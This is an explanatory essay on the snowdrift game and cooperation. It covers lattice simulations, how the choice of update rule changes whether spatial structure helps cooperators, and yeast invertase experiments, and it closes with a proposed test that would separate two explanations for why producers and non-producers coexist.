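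The pattern depended on how fast resources spread. When resources stayed in place, cooperators advanced outwards in a wave, and defectors invaded the rich patches they left behind. When resources spread at a moderate rate, small groups of cooperators moved around and divided, with defectors following them. When resources spread instantly, every site had the same amount. In the example Lin and Weitz show for this case, a single large cluster grew and shrank in ever wider swings until the cooperators died out. Keeping some of the benefit of restoration local therefore seems to matter as much as keeping the players local.

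But the lattice made collapse more likely when the best choice in a depleted environment was to do the opposite of one's partner, as in the snowdrift game. A well-mixed population could then preserve the resource under a wider range of payoffs than one on the lattice. This is probably because these payoffs favor cooperating next to defectors, whereas clusters surround cooperators with other cooperators.

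## The snowdrift game on lattices and in yeast cultures

In Lin and Weitz's simulations, a lattice made environmental collapse more likely when players did best by doing the opposite of their partners. The snowdrift game is the standard game with this property. It describes yeast cells that share the sugar they digest, so biologists can study it in living populations.

### A game in which cooperators keep part of the benefit

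The snowdrift game is named after a story about two drivers on either side of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the road costs c in total. If both shovel, they split the cost. If only one shovels, both get home but the shoveller bears the whole cost. The numbers in brackets are for b = 1 and c = 0.8.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | b − c/2 (0.6) | b − c (0.2) |
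| Defector earns | b (1) | 0 (0) |

Unlike in the donation game, a cooperator benefits from its own work. As long as b is larger than c, cooperating is therefore the better reply to a defector, and defecting is the better reply to a cooperator. If c lies between b and 2b, a lone shoveller makes a loss and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, call this version the blizzard game.

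In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, the average payoffs are

f(C) = x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c)

f(D) = xb.

The gap between them is (b − c) − x(b − c/2). It is positive when cooperators are rare and negative when they are common, so the population settles where it is zero, at

x = (b − c)/(b − c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c).

For b = 1 and c = 0.8, the equilibrium fraction of cooperators is 0.2/0.6, or one third. Everyone then earns 0.33 on average, compared with 0.6 if all cooperated, so the dilemma remains even though cooperators survive.

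### How a lattice can reduce cooperation

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that a lattice often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, even though the game is milder than the prisoner's dilemma, in which lattices can protect cooperators. The lattice raised the share of cooperators when the cost of cooperation was low, but lowered it at moderate costs and eliminated cooperators at high ones.

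Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, examined how this happens when each player has eight neighbours. One player at a time compared its total payoff with a random neighbour's. If the neighbour had earned more, the player copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. The table gives their thresholds, converted to costs for b = 1.

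| Cost c | Share of cooperators in a well-mixed population | Effect of the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| below about 0.18 | above 90% | raises the share to nearly 100% |
| about 0.18 to 0.875 | 90% to 22% | lowers the share, often by more than 10 percentage points |
| 0.875 to 1 | 22% to 0% | eliminates cooperators |

The last threshold follows from the payoffs of a lone cooperator and its neighbors. The cooperator earns 8(b − c), while each defector next to it earns b. The cooperator does at least as well as those defectors if 8(b − c) is at least b, so c can be at most 7/8 of b.

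Cooperators do worse at moderate costs because they form thin, branching clusters. With b = 1 and c = 0.8 again, a cooperator in the front row of a long straight border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.6. A defector facing it touches three cooperators and earns 3, so it may switch to cooperation. Once it does, it sticks out from the front row and earns 2.8. The defector straight ahead of it earns only 1, so the branch can grow outwards. However, the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and earn 4, and none of the cooperators around them earns more. These defectors therefore don't switch, and they may convert the branch back.

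In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator on a thin branch loses to every defector it faces, so only compact clusters last. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator gains 0.2 from each defector, which is enough to keep small fragments alive. EvoLudo, an interactive tutorial on these simulations, describes branches that break off and persist as isolated cooperators, while defectors reduce the larger clusters to skeletons. Near the extinction threshold in the snowdrift game, Fu and colleagues mostly found cooperators alone or in pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma on the same lattice, cooperators near their threshold needed clusters of about 60 to survive.

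Even on a lattice, cooperators survive more easily in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma. They died out in the snowdrift game only when the cost exceeded 87.5% of the benefit, compared with about 15% in the prisoner's dilemma. A single cooperator was also enough to invade in the snowdrift game, whereas invasion in the prisoner's dilemma depended on the size of the initial cluster of cooperators.

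Fu and colleagues describe the branching clusters as negative assortment because cooperators meet more defectors than cooperators once the cost exceeds about 0.48. But this can happen even when p − q is not negative. In a well-mixed population with one third cooperators, p − q is zero, yet a cooperator meets twice as many defectors as cooperators. Their measure describes the shape of clusters well, but it does not show that cooperators meet each other less often than they would by chance.

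### Why the result depends on the update rule

Hauert and Doebeli attributed the difference between the two games to their payoffs. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) found this unconvincing in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. Nowak and May's game lies exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, and a small step across that border changes the payoffs only slightly. It would be odd if a lattice helped cooperators greatly on one side and hurt them on the other.

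Roca and colleagues simulated the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players, several update rules, and lattices with four, six or eight neighbours. When players compared themselves with one random neighbour, the lattice lowered cooperation in the snowdrift game overall and made almost no difference in most prisoner's dilemmas. When players copied the best scorer nearby, lattices with six or eight neighbours raised cooperation in both games. Nowak and May had used this best-scorer rule, while Hauert and Doebeli had used a rule that compares a player with one random neighbour. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) likewise reports that a lattice affects the two games similarly if the update rule stays the same.

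Fu and colleagues nonetheless call their results robust to the update rule. The two claims are compatible because the alternative rule they tested, noisy copying, also has a player compare itself with one random neighbour. Roca and colleagues also found that noisy copying gives much the same result as their first rule when selection is strong.

Weak selection shows the effect of the update rule most clearly. Roca and colleagues quote a result by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak for large random networks in which everyone has k neighbours. The network has the same effect as adding a term Δ to a cooperator's payoff against a defector and subtracting it from a defector's payoff against a cooperator. If one scales the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, the snowdrift game settles at 1 − v + Δ cooperators, where v = c/(2b − c). Under pairwise comparison,

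Δ = (1 − 2v)/(k − 2),

and under death-birth updating,

Δ = (k + 1 − 2v)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The first expression is negative when v exceeds 1/2, or c exceeds two thirds of b. The second is always positive in the snowdrift game, because v is below 1. The table applies these formulas, and a similar one for imitation, to b = 1 and c = 0.8. (Roca and colleagues' manuscript swaps the formulas for death-birth updating and imitation. The assignment used here reproduces the known conditions b/c > k and b/c > k + 2 in the donation game.)

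| Update rule | Cooperators, four neighbours | Cooperators, eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 33% | 33% |
| Pairwise comparison | 17% | 28% |
| Imitation | 55% | 44% |
| Death-birth | 70% | 48% |

With the same payoffs and four neighbours per player, the network can either halve or double the share of cooperators. These networks have few triangles and no spatial layout, so the figures do not apply exactly to a lattice. But they show that the snowdrift payoffs alone do not make population structure harmful to cooperation.

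In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, players choose the best reply to their neighbours' current behaviour instead of copying others. With b = 1, c = 0.8 and eight neighbours, a player should cooperate if at most two of its neighbours do. In a separate study, Roca and colleagues report that a lattice raises cooperation at roughly the costs where it lowered cooperation in Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, and vice versa.

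Copying the best scorer does not always help cooperators either. Vainstein and Arenzon (2014), in *Spatial social dilemmas*, used that rule on a lattice with four neighbours and set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1.4 times that for mutual cooperation. They varied S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector. The lattice helped cooperators when S was below about 0.24 and mostly hurt them above it. Cooperation fell sharply when S rose from 0.5 to 0.65, although a higher S makes cooperating more profitable. Once S exceeds 0.6, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour outscores a defector with two, and this changes which small groups can spread.

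### Yeast that digests sugar outside the cell

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, grows best on simple sugars such as glucose. To live on sucrose, it makes an enzyme called invertase, which splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. This happens between the cell membrane and the cell wall, so most of the sugar escapes and other cells can take it up. Making invertase takes resources away from growth, and a cell that makes none can live on the sugar its neighbours release.

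In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden published experiments in *Nature* in which such cells competed. The defectors lacked the gene for invertase, SUC2. As *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* explains, the cooperators had a working copy of the gene but could not make the amino acid histidine. The researchers could therefore slow the cooperators' growth by supplying less histidine, which had the same effect as raising the cost of cooperation. They also varied the amount of glucose in the medium.

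They found that a producer keeps only about 1% of the sugar it releases and the rest diffuses away. Defectors could invade a culture of cooperators, as expected, but over a wide range of conditions, cooperators could also invade a culture of defectors. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, most competitions converged on a stable mixture. The cultures were well mixed, so the cooperators did not depend on having other cooperators nearby.

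Gore, in *Games microbes play*, attributes this to a benefit that does not rise in proportion to sugar. To see why that matters, suppose that each producer releases one unit of sugar, keeps 1% of it and shares the rest equally with the whole culture. If a fraction x of cells are producers, a producer takes up 0.01 + 0.99x and a non-producer takes up 0.99x. If growth were proportional to sugar, producers would get the same benefit from their extra 0.01 units at any x, and would die out if producing sugar reduced their growth by more than that.

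Suppose instead that growth rises with the square root of sugar, so that the first bit of sugar helps most. The producers' advantage is then

√(0.01 + 0.99x) − √(0.99x).

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements from Gore's cultures. The cost of producing is a reduction in growth, on a scale where one unit of sugar gives a growth of 1. Before subtracting this cost, producing raises a cell's growth by 0.1 when producers are very rare, but by only 0.005 when everyone produces. Producers and non-producers coexist at any cost between these values.

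| Share of its sugar a producer keeps | Glucose added per cell | Cost of producing | Producers in the stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.02 | none |
| 1% | 0 | 0.02 | 5.8% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 24.8% |
| 2% | 0 | 0.02 | 24.5% |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.02 | none |

Producers can persist even if they keep only 1% of the sugar they make, because a starving cell gains a lot from a little sugar. Added glucose removes this advantage by feeding the non-producers too. In the experiments, both cost and glucose affected the outcome. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes three outcomes, depending on the cost and on how much sugar producers capture: non-producers take over, the two types coexist, or producers take over. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* provides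 further evidence that cooperation can spread when producers keep more of the resource for themselves.

Yeast differs from the simple game in several ways. Normal cells make less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so they do not cooperate unconditionally. Gore points out that this is a good strategy in a snowdrift game, because the cells produce mainly when others do not. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) note in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that non-producers can also take up some sucrose directly. They found that a mixture of producers and non-producers can grow better than producers alone. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, the average payoff is (2b − c)(x − x²/2), which rises until everyone cooperates.

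It is also unclear how often the two types compete in nature. *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) reports that all 110 wild strains examined produced invertase. Three further strains from sucrose-rich nectar carried extra copies of the invertase gene and produced more of the enzyme. Bozdag and Greig suggest that differences in invertase production may reflect how much sucrose is available locally rather than cheating.

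*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* goes further, arguing that coexistence in these cultures need not be a puzzle about cooperation. On sucrose alone, a rare producer grows better than a non-producer because it keeps some of its own sugar. This is a fair objection to calling invertase production altruistic. But producers still use resources to make sugar that mostly feeds others, and non-producers still exploit them when producers are common.

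### Yeast in colonies and clumps

Gore also reports that spatial structure always helped cooperators in the yeast experiments, contrary to Hauert and Doebeli's prediction for the snowdrift game. This is less surprising given how much that prediction depends on the update rule. Yeast cells divide, push into free space and use up the sugar around them, rather than comparing payoffs with a neighbour and copying its strategy. Death-birth updating, under which networks help cooperation in the snowdrift game, may be closer to this than pairwise comparison, though neither describes a growing colony accurately.

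In 2013 David Van Dyken and colleagues studied expanding colonies of yeast, using two strains engineered to interact as in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators lost to defectors when the population was not expanding, but increased when it spread across a surface. Only cells near the edge of a colony contribute much to its growth, so chance soon separates the two strains into sectors. Sectors of cooperators then advance faster and overtake those of defectors. Cooperators needed this spatial structure to succeed, whereas in Gore's well-mixed cultures they could survive without it.

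Cells can also create structure by staying attached after they divide. Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2011), in *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast*, altered both invertase production and whether cells stayed attached. Clumps grew in conditions where single cells could not, and competed better against non-producers. This is probably both because the members of a clump usually descend from the same cell, which raises assortment, and because each can catch some of the sugar that the others release. If a cell kept 1% of its own sugar and caught 0.1% of the sugar from each of 19 other cells, it would get 2.9% of one cell's output instead of 1%. Comparing clumps with single cells therefore does not measure the effect of assortment alone.

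The effect of structure depends on the cooperative trait. In 2006 Craig MacLean and Ivana Gudelj studied yeast strains that competed for glucose without sharing an enzyme. One strain used glucose quickly but wastefully, and the other used it slowly but efficiently. MacLean and Gudelj found that the strains could coexist or one could exclude the other, depending on how resources varied in space and time.

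Fu and colleagues suggest using the shape of clusters to identify the game that microbes play, with compact patches indicating a prisoner's dilemma and thin branches a snowdrift game. Vainstein and Arenzon offer some support, since they also found elongated clusters when they simulated the snowdrift game with a different copying rule. But they also found checkerboard patterns, and the sectors in yeast colonies depend on how the colonies grow. Measuring each strain's growth when it is rare would be a more direct test.

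### Scarce glucose or a retained share of the benefit

Requejo and Camacho cite two low-glucose experiments in support of their model, one on yeast by Jansen and colleagues (2005) and one on bacteria by Notley-McRobb and Ferenci (1999). They do not cite Gore's competitions for this, but the invertase system is a good place to test whether the survival of cooperators at low glucose supports their explanation.

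A decline in producers when glucose is added does not by itself show that theft is involved, because a retained share of the benefit leads to the same prediction. In the square-root example, producers make up 5.8% of the culture without added glucose and disappear when the medium supplies 0.06 units per cell. Scarcity helps them without any theft, because the 1% of sugar they keep is then worth more. Running the experiment in a chemostat, as Requejo and Camacho propose, would not settle the matter either. *Coexisting with cheaters* models enzyme producers and cheaters in a chemostat as players in a snowdrift game, also without theft.

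The share of sugar that producers retain explains invertase production better than Requejo and Camacho's model does. Researchers have measured this share, and the producer bears the cost, as in the snowdrift game, whereas in Requejo and Camacho's model the defector bears it.

Separating the two explanations would require changing the share of sugar that producers retain while keeping glucose scarce. Researchers could engineer a producer that releases invertase into the medium instead of holding it in the cell wall. In a vigorously mixed culture, producers and non-producers would then receive the same amount of sugar. The culture would have to stay at a constant density, and each competition should be run twice, starting once with very few producers and once with very few non-producers.

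| Conditions | If the retained share explains coexistence | If scarcity alone explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce glucose, normal retained share | coexistence | coexistence |
| Plentiful glucose, normal retained share | producers die out | producers die out |
| Scarce glucose, no retained share | producers die out | coexistence |

Only the last row distinguishes between the explanations. For a fair comparison, the altered strain must have the same cost and release as much sugar as the original. Researchers would also have to check that producers have no other growth advantage, since *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* mentions work that found several.

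Even if producers died out in the last row, Requejo and Camacho's model would not be refuted, because it concerns theft. Testing the model directly would require a strain that spends its own resources to take those of other cells, for example by releasing a toxin and feeding on the cells it kills. Researchers could then lower the nutrient supply in a chemostat and see whether the victims begin to survive near the predicted threshold.
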